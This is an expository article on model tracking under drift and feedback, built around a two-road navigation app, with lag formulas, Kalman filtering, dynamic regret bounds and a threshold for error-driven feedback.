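# Can a slowly updating model keep track of a world that its own optimiser keeps changing?

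## The loop between a model, its optimiser and the world

A system that acts on the world to achieve an objective usually works from a model, meaning an estimate of the conditions that determine how its actions turn out. A central bank sets interest rates from an estimate of inflationary pressure, a shop reorders stock from an estimate of demand, and a navigation app picks routes from an estimate of travel times. These conditions change, partly because of outside events and partly because of the system's own actions, as when a rate rise cools the economy or a recommended route fills with cars. The model takes time to revise and leaves things out. Control engineers, economists and machine-learning researchers have all studied when such a model stays accurate enough to act on despite these changes, and several arguments about the safety of advanced AI depend on the answer.

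### One turn of the loop

In a hypothetical town with two roads into the centre, a highway and a back road, every driver follows the same navigation app. The app collects travel times from drivers' phones, revises its estimate for each road and recommends a road to each driver. The recommendations change how many cars use each road, which changes the travel times the app collects for its next revision.

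The part of the app that picks routes is the optimiser. The true travel time on the highway is the world state, θ, and the app's current estimate of it is the model, m. The gap between them is the tracking error, e = θ − m. At each step the app corrects a fraction of the gap it observes, and that fraction is the update rate, η:

m(t+1) = m(t) + η e(t)

Suppose the highway takes 30 minutes, the app's estimate is 20 and η is 0.2. The next three estimates are 22, 23.6 and about 24.9. If the highway stayed at 30 minutes, the gap would shrink by a fifth at every step and the estimate would approach 30. If the highway keeps getting slower, the estimate stays below the actual time. Lag is the part of the tracking error caused by the model correcting more slowly than the world changes.

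The rule is a simplification that estimates one number from observations without noise. Learning systems adjust many numbers at once, but they often use a rule of the same form. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) trains a predictor by moving each parameter in proportion to a step size η, the latest prediction error and the parameter's influence on the prediction.

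Two more quantities describe how the world responds to the app. When the app underestimates the highway trip, it sends too many cars onto the highway, which slows further. Feedback strength, k, is how much extra the world moves per step for each unit of tracking error. If each minute of underestimate adds a tenth of a minute to the trip by the next step, k is 0.1, and a ten-minute error adds one minute. Sensitivity, s, concerns the forecast itself rather than its error. It is how far the target of prediction moves when the deployed model moves by one unit. Suppose a published forecast of 20 minutes attracts enough cars to make the real trip 26 minutes, while a forecast of 24 minutes produces a trip of exactly 24. Raising the forecast by four minutes shortened the trip by two, so s is 0.5. An app retrained on the traffic produced by the 24-minute forecast would forecast 24 minutes again. Researchers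 in performative prediction, the study of forecasts that change what they forecast, call such a model performatively stable.

Routing software has mostly left out the effect of its own routes on traffic. *Three Pillars Towards Next-Generation Routing System* (2024) reports that routing algorithms optimise each query separately against predicted traffic, and that existing traffic predictors cannot take the resulting routes as an input. The paper proposes feeding the routing results back into the prediction.

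### Where the movement comes from

Exogenous drift is change that would happen whatever the app recommends, such as the effect of snow, school holidays and population growth on travel times. Endogenous non-stationarity is change in the world's behaviour caused by the optimiser's own actions or deployment. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) define it formally in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They start from P(s′|s,a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ after action a in state s. In the standard set-up, P stays the same whichever policy, or rule for choosing actions, the system follows. Once a policy π operates among people, institutions and other algorithms that adapt to it, P becomes P<sub>π</sub>, which depends on the policy. Their definition covers only the adaptations of other agents. Here the term also covers effects such as the wear that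 diverted lorries cause on a road surface.

Most real cases mix the two sources of change. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) reviews the branch of machine learning in which a program keeps learning from rewards for its actions. It sorts the causes of change into passive ones, which are independent of the program's actions, active ones, which depend on them, and hybrids. The navigation app faces a hybrid, and a ten-minute slowdown looks the same in its phone data whether rain or the app's own advice caused it.

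A change in the world's state is also different from a change in the law that governs it. Suppose the highway takes 10 minutes plus 0.02 minutes for every car on it. With 1,000 cars the trip takes 30 minutes, and with 700 it takes 24. The state has changed, but the law relating cars to minutes is the same. If the council closes a lane, the trip may take 30 minutes with 700 cars, and then the law has changed. An app that had learned the old law perfectly would now make errors at every traffic level.

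A larger description of the state removes this difference. If the state includes the number of open lanes, the closure becomes an ordinary change of state under a fixed law that covers both cases. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) does this for gradual change by writing drifting laws as fixed functions of a hidden parameter that moves over time, for instance along a noisy sine wave. Khetarpal and colleagues state more generally that if the transition probabilities and rewards depend on time, adding time to the state as an unobserved variable makes them fixed. The world then has fixed laws, but the agent observes only part of its state.

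Sometimes the way an optimiser changes the world makes the problem tractable. *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (2026) concerns a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions, each of which alters a hidden state that affects later rewards. The state follows fixed, linear laws. If these are also stable, the influence of old actions decays geometrically, so a finite window of recent actions can adequately replace the whole history. Traffic often behaves this way, since this morning's diversions affect this afternoon's traffic but hardly affect next month's. Without stability, a finite window can miss lasting effects, such as those of a diversion that puts a roadside café out of business.

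A model with limited capacity cannot always carry the larger state. Khetarpal and colleagues call the rewritten problem unwieldy in the general case, because the next observation may depend on an unlimited stretch of history. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this limit by defining an environment as non-stationary for an agent if new observations never stop providing information about the future that the agent's memory lacks. The same world can therefore be stationary for an agent that remembers everything and non-stationary for one that stores only a few facts. The paper illustrates this with Rule 110, a row of cells that all follow one simple, unchanging rule. An observer who sees only a few of the cells keeps seeing changes it could not predict, because they originate in cells it cannot see.

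A bigger computer does not close the gap completely. Lewandowski and colleagues model an agent as a computation running inside its environment and prove that the size of its internal state always limits what it can do. The proof guarantees that something stays outside the agent's reach, but not that the missing part matters for its decisions. A navigation app, for example, doesn't need a model of the whole town. Later sections cover how much a limited class of models loses. This loss is called approximation error, the error that remains even with the best model in the class.

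Continual revision can therefore help even when the world's laws never change. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, by Sutton, Koop and Silver, presents a small stationary problem on which an algorithm that keeps tracking does better than any that converges, and reports the same result for a larger problem, learning to play computer Go. Similarly, an app that can store only one travel time for the highway does better by updating it through the day than by settling on the daily average, even though the daily pattern repeats exactly.

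### Three speeds

Whether η = 0.2 counts as slow depends on how often the app applies it and on what happens between updates. The optimiser hands out a new route every second or so, while the app may revise its model every few minutes. In response, a queue builds in a quarter of an hour, drivers' habits shift over months, and the council's road plans take years. Engineers call it timescale separation when one part of a system changes so slowly that a faster part can treat it as fixed. The app can safely treat the road plan as fixed, but not the queue.

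Trivedi and colleagues point to the opposite mismatch in AI systems. Developers can make model updates and policy changes in days that might take an organisation months, while new skills, revised routines, laws and norms take weeks to years to develop. The optimiser may therefore act many times before the world has fully responded to its first action.

*Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) models how delayed information affects traffic. Cars enter two identical roads at a constant total rate, and trips lengthen as a road fills. Drivers tend to pick the road with the shorter reported time, but the reports describe the roads as they were some time earlier. Nothing outside the system changes. With up-to-date reports, traffic settles into an even split, provided the two roads can carry the inflow. With a modest delay,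 a small initial imbalance swings back and forth and dies away. Above a critical delay, the swings grow until both roads jam, even though the roads could have handled the inflow. This happens because drivers keep choosing the road that was faster when the measurement was made, and by the time the crowding shows up in the reports, too many of them have already committed.

Krall and colleagues also tested a slower signal, reporting travel times averaged over a past period. When the reports were delayed by ten times the travel time on an empty road, averaging almost never did harm and raised the inflow that the roads could handle. When the delay was only one such travel time, averaging always lowered that inflow, because averaging adds its own delay. Withholding the information from some drivers could also prevent the jam. These results come from equations and from simulations on a small street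 grid, so the critical delays do not carry over to any actual town. But they show that whether a faster or slower model is better depends on the other two speeds.

### What counts as keeping track

People use "keeping track" to mean at least four things: a small error in the model's parameters, good prediction of the next observation, low regret (little loss compared with some alternative course of action), and success at the objective itself. A model that achieves one of these tends to achieve the others in a fixed world that the optimiser does not affect, but when the optimiser keeps changing the world, the model can achieve one and fail badly at another.

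In the two-road example with 1,000 drivers, the highway takes 10 minutes plus 0.02 minutes per car, and the back road takes 15 minutes plus 0.03 minutes per car. The app still estimates 35 minutes for the back road because of roadworks that have since ended, so it sends everyone by the highway, which takes 30 minutes. Every day it forecasts a 30-minute highway trip and no cars on the back road, and both forecasts are exactly right. The back-road forecast is right because the app acted on it by sending everyone the other way. With no cars on the back road, the app gets no phone data on the real travel time there, and the update rule has no observed error to correct.

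This app's next-step predictions are perfect, but its parameter error on the back road is 20 minutes. If 300 drivers took the back road, both roads would take 24 minutes, so each driver loses six minutes a day while the app appears to be meeting its objective. A few test trips would show that the back-road figure is out of date. Such trips are part of the maintenance cost, which is all the data, computation, experiments and disruption needed to keep a model current.

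The value of regret depends on whether the comparison allows for the world's response to different choices. Dynamic regret compares the accumulated loss with that of the best choice at each moment, taking the sequence of losses as given. The back road takes 15 minutes when empty, so dynamic regret is 15 minutes per driver per day. But if an app sent all 1,000 drivers there, the trip would take 45 minutes. Policy regret compares the loss with what another policy would have suffered once the world had responded to it. Compared with a policy of sending 300 cars by the back road, policy regret is six minutes. In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) likewise consider the standard definition of regret inadequate against opponents who adapt during the game.

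Low dynamic regret does not guarantee that the objective is met either. With 700 cars on the highway and 300 on the back road, no driver gains by switching, so dynamic regret is zero. Yet a split of 650 and 350 has a slightly lower average travel time, about 23.9 minutes. The difference is trivial in this town but may not be elsewhere. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from commercial services, and raised the share of drivers who followed them from none to all. At full adoption, the number of different road segments in use fell by up to 14%. In heavy traffic in Rome, once adoption passed a threshold, routes from Bing Maps raised carbon dioxide emissions as much as 9.1% above the level with no adoption, but in Milan, routes from Google Maps and TomTom cut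 emissions by 19–22% at full adoption. The routes relied on typical traffic rather than live data, so the simulated services never revised their models in response to the congestion they caused. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the routes on traffic and does not show how much live correction would have helped.

A loop can also settle into a bad state that a model could forecast very accurately. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) proves that traffic in its model converges to a stable equilibrium, and finds that in some cases part of the demand never gets through and builds up at the starting point.

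*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) links two of the four achievements. It proves that if an agent does nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices reveal an approximate model of the environment's transition probabilities. The error in the estimate of a probability P is at most √(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ))), where n is the greatest number of sub-goals in sequence and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.075. If an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even perfect performance does not imply that it has a model. The theorem also assumes a fully observed environment whose laws stay fixed, so it does not cover the app with the unvisited back road or any world that the optimiser is changing.

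More precisely, the question is whether the tracking error always stays within some bound, and whether that bound is small enough for the objective. The answer depends on how fast the model is revised, the optimiser acts and the world responds, on the exogenous drift, the feedback strength k and the sensitivity s, and on the limits of what the model can represent. A travel-time estimate that is never more than forty minutes out has a bounded error but is useless for choosing a road, whereas one that is never more than two minutes out is good enough.

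## How far a slow model lags when the world moves by itself

The simplest case is a world that ignores the optimiser, so that k and s are both zero and all movement is exogenous drift. Suppose snow is building up on the highway and adds d minutes to the trip at every step, whatever route the drivers take. The app corrects a fraction η of the gap, and the snow then adds d to what remains:

e(t+1) = (1 − η) e(t) + d

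The gap stops changing when the correction, ηe, equals the new movement, d, which happens at e = d/η. With d = 0.5 and η = 0.2, a gap of ten minutes shrinks to 8.5, 7.3 and 6.3 minutes and levels off at 2.5. A gap that starts at zero grows to the same 2.5. If the world moves at a steady speed, the lag therefore stays bounded however small η is, but it can still be large enough to make the model useless. With d still at 0.5, lowering η to 0.01 gives a lag of 50 minutes.

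### Why the fastest update is rarely the best

The formula d/η suggests setting η to 1, which would cut the lag to half a minute. But real observations contain noise. One phone is in a car stuck behind a tractor and another is in a car that caught every green light. Suppose each observation is the true travel time plus an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The app can't separate this error from a real change in the road, so it corrects a fraction η of both. In the long run, the average squared tracking error is

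(d/η)² + ησ²/(2 − η)

The left-hand term is the square of the lag. The other is the variance that noise leaves in the estimate. Each step multiplies the existing variance by (1 − η)² and adds η²σ², so the variance settles at ησ²/(2 − η). With d = 0.5 and σ = 5 minutes, the errors are as follows.

| Update rate η | Lag (minutes) | Typical error from noise (minutes) | Typical total error (minutes) |
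|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

An update rate η near 0.3 is best here, though anything between 0.2 and 0.5 does almost as well. Updating too slowly is much worse, because the squared lag grows as 1/η².

### A bound for models with many parameters

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, prove a bound of the same form for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training machine-learning models. At each step the method estimates the slope of the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits, from noisy data and moves the parameters downhill by η times that slope. The best parameters drift, and Δ² is an upper limit on their average squared movement per step. The variance of the noise in the slope is at most σ².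 The curvature of the loss lies between μ and L, so μ measures how strongly the slope pulls the model back where the pull is weakest. The expected squared error after t steps is at most a constant multiple of

(1 − μη)<sup>t</sup> e(0)² + ησ²/μ + (Δ/(μη))²

The term with e(0) is what remains of the initial error, and it shrinks geometrically, halving about every seven steps if μη is 0.1. The noise term, ησ²/μ, doesn't shrink over time because every update adds new noise. The drift term is the squared lag from the snow example with μη in place of η, because a flatter loss produces a weaker correction for the same error.

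After a long run only noise and drift matter. Their sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to η is zero, that is, where σ²/μ = 2Δ²/(μ²η³). This gives the best rate:

η = (2Δ²/(μσ²))<sup>1/3</sup>

At this rate the drift term is exactly half the noise term. The theorem covers only rates up to 1/(2L), so the formula doesn't apply above that cap. In the direction where the loss curves most, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηL. If ηL is more than 1, the model overshoots, and if it is more than 2, the error grows with each step. The cap keeps ηL at or below 1/2, and the proof uses that margin to control the noise.

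The table below sets μ, σ, L and the constant in the bound to one.

| Drift per step Δ | Best rate η | Squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.088 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 (reaches the cap) | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.5 (capped) | 4.5 | 2.1 |

Below the cap, ten times faster drift raises the squared error by a factor of only 4.6, because a higher update rate offsets much of the change. Above the cap, the rate can't rise further, and the lag grows in proportion to the drift. The 4.5 in the last row partly reflects the limits of the theorem. With these values, gradient descent is the same as the app's own rule, which remains stable up to η = 2. Copying the latest observation (η = 1) would give a squared error of 2.

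Inverting the bound gives the amount of drift a given objective can tolerate. Below the cap, keeping the typical error under ε requires Δ below about μ²ε³/(2.6σ²), so halving the tolerated error divides the tolerable drift by eight. *Operational Regimes in Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) reaches the same cube law for a tracker that averages a sliding window of recent observations. Its classifier, which is intended for wireless channels among other uses, stays correct as long as the drift rate is below a threshold that grows with the cube of the classifier's margin for error.

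A cleverer algorithm can't escape this trade-off in general. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) studies a single drifting number observed through independent Gaussian noise. Over a range of moderate drift, a well-chosen constant rate keeps the worst-case error within a constant factor of the smallest possible, even compared with estimators that know the noise level and the limit on movement and can use future observations. Noise that persists from one observation to the next increases the error. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.5, as they might when many phones are stuck behind the same tractor, the effective noise variance triples and the squared error roughly doubles.

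The best rate for following slow drift is slow to remove a large initial error. Cutler and colleagues start at the cap and repeatedly move the rate halfway towards its best long-run value. With constants again set to one, Δ = 0.01 and an initial squared error of 100, their formulas give about 18 steps to reach the long-run error, compared with about 80 at the constant rate of 0.058.

The model also lags after a sudden change in the world. At an update rate of 0.058, it needs 12 steps to halve the gap. To handle such changes, *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (Madani, 2024) gives a memory-limited predictor a separate update rate for each item it tracks. Each rate can rise after a change and then fall again. A hybrid method of this kind did well in a range of situations, on data that included sequences of Unix commands and natural-language text, but it needed extra memory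 and computation.

### Filters that use a model of the drift

Signal engineers worked on moving targets long before machine learning researchers did. An adaptive filter in a telephone, for example, cancels an echo whose path changes as the caller moves. Cutler and colleagues trace early work on drifting targets to 1965 and report that most studies of algorithms for tracking them concerned least mean squares and its variants. Least mean squares predicts a signal as a weighted sum of inputs and adjusts the weights by stochastic gradient descent on the squared error. An engineer who sets η therefore faces the same choice between lag and noise.

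The Kalman filter, which dates from 1960, computes the rate from the statistics of the drift and the noise. Suppose the highway's travel time takes a random step up or down each time, with variance q, and each observation has noise variance σ². The filter keeps track of how uncertain its estimate is. It corrects a large fraction of the gap while that uncertainty is high and a smaller fraction as the uncertainty falls, until the fraction settles at the η that solves

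η²/(1 − η) = q/σ²

With random steps of typically half a minute and noise of 5 minutes, q/σ² is 0.01, the rate η settles at 0.095 and the typical error is 1.6 minutes. Under steady snowfall with steps of the same size, the best rate was about 0.3 and the typical error 2.7 minutes. A slow model lags less when the steps are random because they partly cancel.

A designer who knows that the drift is steady can remove the lag by including the drift's speed in the model. If the app adds an estimated speed to its forecast at each step, and raises that speed whenever the forecast turns out too low, any lasting gap would keep changing the speed, so the gap can settle only at zero. But when the snow stops, the app keeps adding minutes until its estimated speed has fallen back to zero. *LongTails* (2026), a collection of results from automated research, includes a velocity-tracking algorithm whose error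 is guaranteed to be below the usual floor of noise plus drift when the drift is smooth enough. The result needs independent checking, but it agrees with the simple calculation.

Momentum looks similar but does not reliably help. This common addition to gradient descent adds a fraction β of the previous step to the new one. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (Sahu, Hogan and Wells, 2026) proves that under worst-case drift, a large β causes a period of lag that no tuning removes. In the paper's experiments on drifting regression problems and a small neural network, more momentum made tracking worse. Under steady drift, the lag is (1 − β)d/η, smaller than without momentum at the same η. The extra lag must therefore come from drift that changes speed or direction, when old gradients keep pushing the model the way the world used to move.

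The Kalman filter's advantage depends on having the right statistics. Suppose the designer assumes random steps of half a minute but the real steps are 5 minutes. The filter still settles at η = 0.095, and its typical error is nearly 12 minutes, compared with 6.4 at the correct rate of 0.62. The filter still computes its uncertainty as 1.6 minutes, because the standard calculation uses the assumed statistics and not the filter's actual errors.

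### Regret against a moving target

The results so far assume a typical speed of drift. Dynamic regret bounds instead let the target move in any pattern, and they grow with the total distance it moves. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) describes the basic problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses a point, such as a farm's production plan, and only then sees the cost function for that step. The cost functions are convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false minima. The learner's total cost can be compared with that of any sequence of choices, and the path length P is the total distance that this sequence moves over T steps.

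For gradient descent with a step size of order 1/√T, Zinkevich's analysis gives regret of order √T(1 + P). *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) proves that no algorithm can guarantee better than order √(T(1 + P)), and gives an algorithm, Ader, that achieves it. With T = 10,000, P = 100 and all constants set to one, Zinkevich's bound is 10,100. This is more than one per step, so it guarantees nothing, because no step can add more than one to the regret. Ader's bound is about 1,005, or 0.1 per step. The bounds differ because Zinkevich's analysis uses a step size of 0.01, which suits a target that stays still, while a target that moves this far needs a step size of about 0.1.

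*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) instead measures how much the cost functions change. It takes the largest change in cost at any point in each step, and limits the sum of these changes over all T steps to a variation budget, V. With convex costs and noisy gradients, the best achievable regret is of order √T in a fixed world and V<sup>1/3</sup>T<sup>2/3</sup> in a changing one. If the costs also have a minimum curvature, like μ above, the rates are log T and √(VT).

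A simple procedure shows where V<sup>1/3</sup>T<sup>2/3</sup> comes from. The learner runs an ordinary algorithm for a batch of b steps, discards what it has learned, and starts again. Learning adds about √b of extra loss in each batch, or T/√b over all T/b batches. Using one fixed benchmark within each batch while the world moves adds at most 2bV. Longer batches average out more noise but follow the world less closely. The total is smallest when b is of order (T/V)<sup>2/3</sup>, which gives the stated rate.

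Dividing by T gives a regret per step of order (V/T)<sup>1/3</sup>, which depends only on the average movement per step. It vanishes over time only if V grows more slowly than T. Besbes and colleagues prove that if V grows in proportion to T, every policy has regret proportional to T, whether or not it restarts. Their lower bound uses a world that switches at random between two nearly identical cost functions, so that by the time a learner has enough noisy data to identify the current function, the next switch is due. Regret per step can vanish even if the world never settles down. For example, if the change at step t has size 1/√t, the total movement grows without limit, but only as √T.

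A model can keep track of the world even when its regret grows in proportion to time. While snow falls steadily, the app is 2.5 minutes behind at every step, so its total loss grows in proportion to time but its error stays bounded. Besbes and colleagues note that the drifting problems in the Kalman filter literature are typically of this kind. For such problems, the bound on the error is a more useful measure than regret.

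### When nobody knows how fast the world moves

The best rate depends on the drift and the noise, which a designer seldom knows. Ader runs several copies of gradient descent, with step sizes that double from one copy to the next, and acts on their average, weighted towards copies with lower past losses. For T = 10,000 it needs only eight copies. Khodadadian applies the same idea to tracking error, but scores the copies against extra observations of the target that are correct on average. In the town, a survey car could supply these observations by driving the highway at every step, which would add to the maintenance cost.

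Aggarwal (2026), in *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, removes nearly all the remaining prior knowledge. The learner sees one noisy gradient per step, and the noise may have such extreme outliers that its variance is infinite. If G is the largest gradient, D is the width of the set of choices, Λ = 1 + P/D, and the noise has a finite p-th moment of at most σ<sup>p</sup> for some p between 1 and 2, the best achievable regret is of order

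GD√(TΛ) + σD T<sup>1/p</sup>Λ<sup>(p−1)/p</sup>

or GDT if that is smaller. The first part is the price of following a moving target even with perfect gradients, and the rest is the price of noise. For any fixed p above 1, Aggarwal's algorithm achieves this rate up to a constant factor without knowing G, σ, p or P. It runs learners that restart at different intervals, from every step to never, and weights them by performance. Not knowing T in advance multiplies the bound by at most 3.4. The constant grows as p approaches 1, and whether any algorithm can avoid this is an open question.

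These guarantees require the gradient, which shows which way to improve. A navigation app may lack this feedback if it records travel times only on the roads its drivers use. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (2026) reports that when learners receive only the loss of the action they took, earlier methods had to know the drift, or an upper limit on it, in advance to achieve the best scaling.

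Aggarwal also assumes that the sequence of losses is fixed before the learner starts. Besbes and colleagues allow the world to react to the learner's past choices, but only within a budget set in advance. If tracking errors cause the world to move, the total movement depends on how well the learner tracks, so nobody can set the budget beforehand.

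## When the optimiser's own actions cause the movement

When the app's recommendations also change the roads, they add to the movement the model has to track. If this extra movement grows with the size of the optimiser's actions, the model's lag is larger but stays bounded. If it grows with the model's error, the model can lose track of the world entirely.

### Feedback from actions and feedback from errors

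Suppose the app sends u lorries down the highway at every step, and each lorry wears the surface enough to add g minutes to every later trip. The lorries then add gu to the exogenous drift d:

e(t+1) = (1 − η) e(t) + d + gu

The lag settles at (d + gu)/η. In the snowfall example, where d = 0.5 and η = 0.2, the lag is 2.5 minutes before counting the optimiser's own effect. If each lorry adds 0.01 minutes, 30 lorries raise the lag to 4 minutes and 60 raise it to 5.5. Limiting the number of lorries therefore also limits the lag. A faster optimiser increases the lag, because sending ten times as many lorries between updates makes gu ten times as large.

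Now suppose the highway ends in a bottleneck. When the app underestimates the delay, it sends more cars than the bottleneck can clear, and the surplus joins a queue that remains after the forecast improves. Each minute of underestimate adds k minutes of queue per step:

e(t+1) = (1 + k − η) e(t) + d

At each step, the update removes ηe from the gap and the growing queue adds ke. If η is greater than k, the gap settles at e = d/(η − k), where the net correction, (η − k)e, equals the drift, d. If k is greater than η, the queue adds more error than the update removes, and the gap never settles. Update rates above 2 + k also fail because the model overshoots, but a slow model is far below that limit. The results below use η = 0.1 and d = 0.01.

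| Feedback strength k | Error settles at | Steps to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.067 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 14 |
| 0.09 | 1.0 | 69 |
| 0.11 | no limit | – |

At k = 0.11, an error that starts at zero reaches 1.7 after 100 steps and 144 after 500. The threshold does not depend on the drift. Without exogenous drift, any initial error would still grow by 1% per step.

Close to the threshold, feedback causes most of the movement. Once the error has settled, the world moves by ηe per step, and feedback accounts for ke of that, a share of k/η. At k = 0.09 the world moves by 0.1 per step, of which only 0.01 is exogenous, so an engineer who attributed all of it to outside events would overestimate the exogenous drift tenfold. Early on, it is also hard to tell which side of the threshold a system is on. Starting from zero, the error after 20 steps is 0.18 at k = 0.09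 and 0.22 at k = 0.11.

Feedback also raises the best update rate. If the observations contain noise with standard deviation σ, the average squared error in the long run is

(d/(η − k))² + η²σ²/((η − k)(2 + k − η))

When k = 0, this is the formula for a world that the optimiser's actions don't affect. The table compares no feedback with k = 0.1, using the snowfall numbers, d = 0.5 and σ = 5 minutes.

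| Update rate η | Typical error, k = 0 (minutes) | Typical error, k = 0.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

The best rate rises from about 0.3 to about 0.4. Updating too fast does about as much harm as before, but updating too slowly does far more harm than it did, so a designer who is unsure of k should lean towards the faster rate. This advice applies when the world responds to the model's errors. If people instead respond to each revision of the model, revising it faster can cause more movement.

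A negative k reduces the tracking error, because the world then moves towards the estimate. Suppose a lender overestimates the risk that a borrower will default and charges a higher interest rate. The higher repayments make default more likely, so the estimate becomes more accurate. But the borrower is worse off, and the lender may be too.

Real responses only resemble these two formulas. Road wear and the price changes caused by large trades depend mainly on how much the optimiser does. The literature on learning systems includes two more examples of this kind: recommendations that change users' tastes, and loan decisions that, as Cutler and colleagues note, alter borrowers' credit scores. Error-driven feedback is more typical when people exploit a model's mistakes. For example, spammers send more of whatever a filter currently misses, which makes the filter's estimate of those messages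 even more wrong. Cutler and colleagues also describe "gaming", in which people change their attributes to get a favourable label from a published classifier. This resembles error-driven feedback when the changes work only because the classifier has misjudged what the attributes mean.

No real response grows forever. The queue, for example, can't contain more cars than the town has. Suppose k = 0.11, η = 0.1 and d = 0.01 as before, but feedback can add at most 0.5 per step. The error then stops growing at (0.01 + 0.5)/0.1 = 5.1, from the formula for action-driven feedback with the cap in place of gu. That is 51 times the error without feedback, so crossing the threshold can make a model useless even when the response is limited.

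### A budget for the world's movement

The two formulas describe how a single number changes under a known rule. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) covers a much wider class of systems but addresses the narrower question of how well a system's recorded performance predicts its performance one step later, after the world has changed.

The recorded performance is the average loss that each deployed model suffered on the data of its own step. The next-step performance is the average loss that the same models would be expected to suffer on the following step's data. Zaichyk bounds the gap between the two averages over T steps with a drift budget:

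C<sub>T</sub> = Σ (d<sub>t</sub> + ακ<sub>t</sub>)

Here d<sub>t</sub> is how far the data distribution would move at step t if the learner did nothing, κ<sub>t</sub> is approximately how much further the learner's action moves it, and α is a constant that converts between the two. Distances are Fisher–Rao distances, which measure how easily data could distinguish two distributions. For a bell curve whose width stays the same, the distance is the change in the mean divided by the standard deviation. If a trip's time has a standard deviation of 5 minutes and snow adds half a minute to the mean, the distribution moves by 0.1.

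The proof splits the gap into two parts. One is sampling luck, since the recorded losses come from a finite number of random observations. It shrinks as 1/√T. The other is the change in each model's expected loss when the world moves from one step to the next. If a small movement changes the expected loss by at most a fixed multiple of the distance, the average change is at most a multiple of C<sub>T</sub>/T. There is also a remainder that grows with the square of the learner's actions. When that remainder is small enough, and C is a limit on the expected budget, the expected gap is at most of order

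T<sup>−1/2</sup> + C/T

With all constants set to one and movement of 0.1 per step, the terms for sampling luck and movement are both 0.1 after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the sampling term has fallen to 0.01 but the movement term is still 0.1, since a longer record reduces only the sampling term.

Zaichyk proves that no analysis can remove the second term for the whole class of systems. The proof constructs a world that alternates between two nearby states and a system that always deploys whichever of two models will have its loss raised by the next move. The system records each loss just before the move raises it, so the recorded loss is too low at every step, and the gap is at least a constant multiple of C/T. This is a worst case, and in other systems moves that raise the loss may cancel moves that lower it, so the gap can stay small even when the world moves a long way.

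According to a further theorem, the performance record may not reveal the drift. In its construction, the world repeatedly moves a short distance δ in one of two directions and returns. Each excursion changes the next-step loss in proportion to δ, but it takes about 1/δ² noisy observations to tell the two directions apart, and the world stays away for only one step. Zaichyk concludes that, in the worst case, every estimate of next-step performance has an error of at least order C/T.

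This seems too strong as stated. The proof lets the estimator see every observation, and it adds up the differences between possible paths as if they could never cancel. Anyone who has the observations can score each old model on the next step's data. If losses are bounded, the average of these scores is within order 1/√T of the next-step performance, however fast the world moves.

The claim does hold for someone who sees only the recorded losses. Suppose the system uses a direction-sensitive model while the world is at its starting point, and switches to a model with a constant loss during each excursion. The recorded losses then look the same whichever way the world moved, but the next-step losses differ. A navigation app should therefore keep the raw travel times as well as the forecast errors, and test yesterday's model on today's traffic.

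### What the experiments tested

Zaichyk ran two simulations of the budget. In the simpler one, the learner saw one observation per step and estimated the mean of a five-dimensional bell curve by averaging everything it had seen. The mean moved in random directions, and feedback added a push proportional to the learner's current estimate. The runs covered six levels of exogenous movement and five feedback strengths, with 2,000 steps per run and 12 random seeds. The average change in loss between steps was close to a linear function of C<sub>T</sub>/T, and the line, with α fitted at 2.89, accounted for about 97% of the variation. In a second set of runs, with lengths from 200 to 12,800 steps, the sampling term shrank as the runs got longer and the drift term stayed roughly constant, as the theorem predicts.

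The other simulation trained a neural network with 128 hidden units, one example at a time, to imitate a "teacher", a fixed set of 64 nonlinear features whose weights drifted randomly. Feedback also moved the teacher's weights in a direction that depended on where the two disagreed. Zaichyk fitted the performance gap as the sum of a sampling term, an exogenous term and a feedback term, using runs of 800, 1,600 and 3,200 steps. The fit gave α ≈ 2.67 and R² ≈ 0.81, and the relationship was still roughly linear in the 6,400-step runs left out of the fit.

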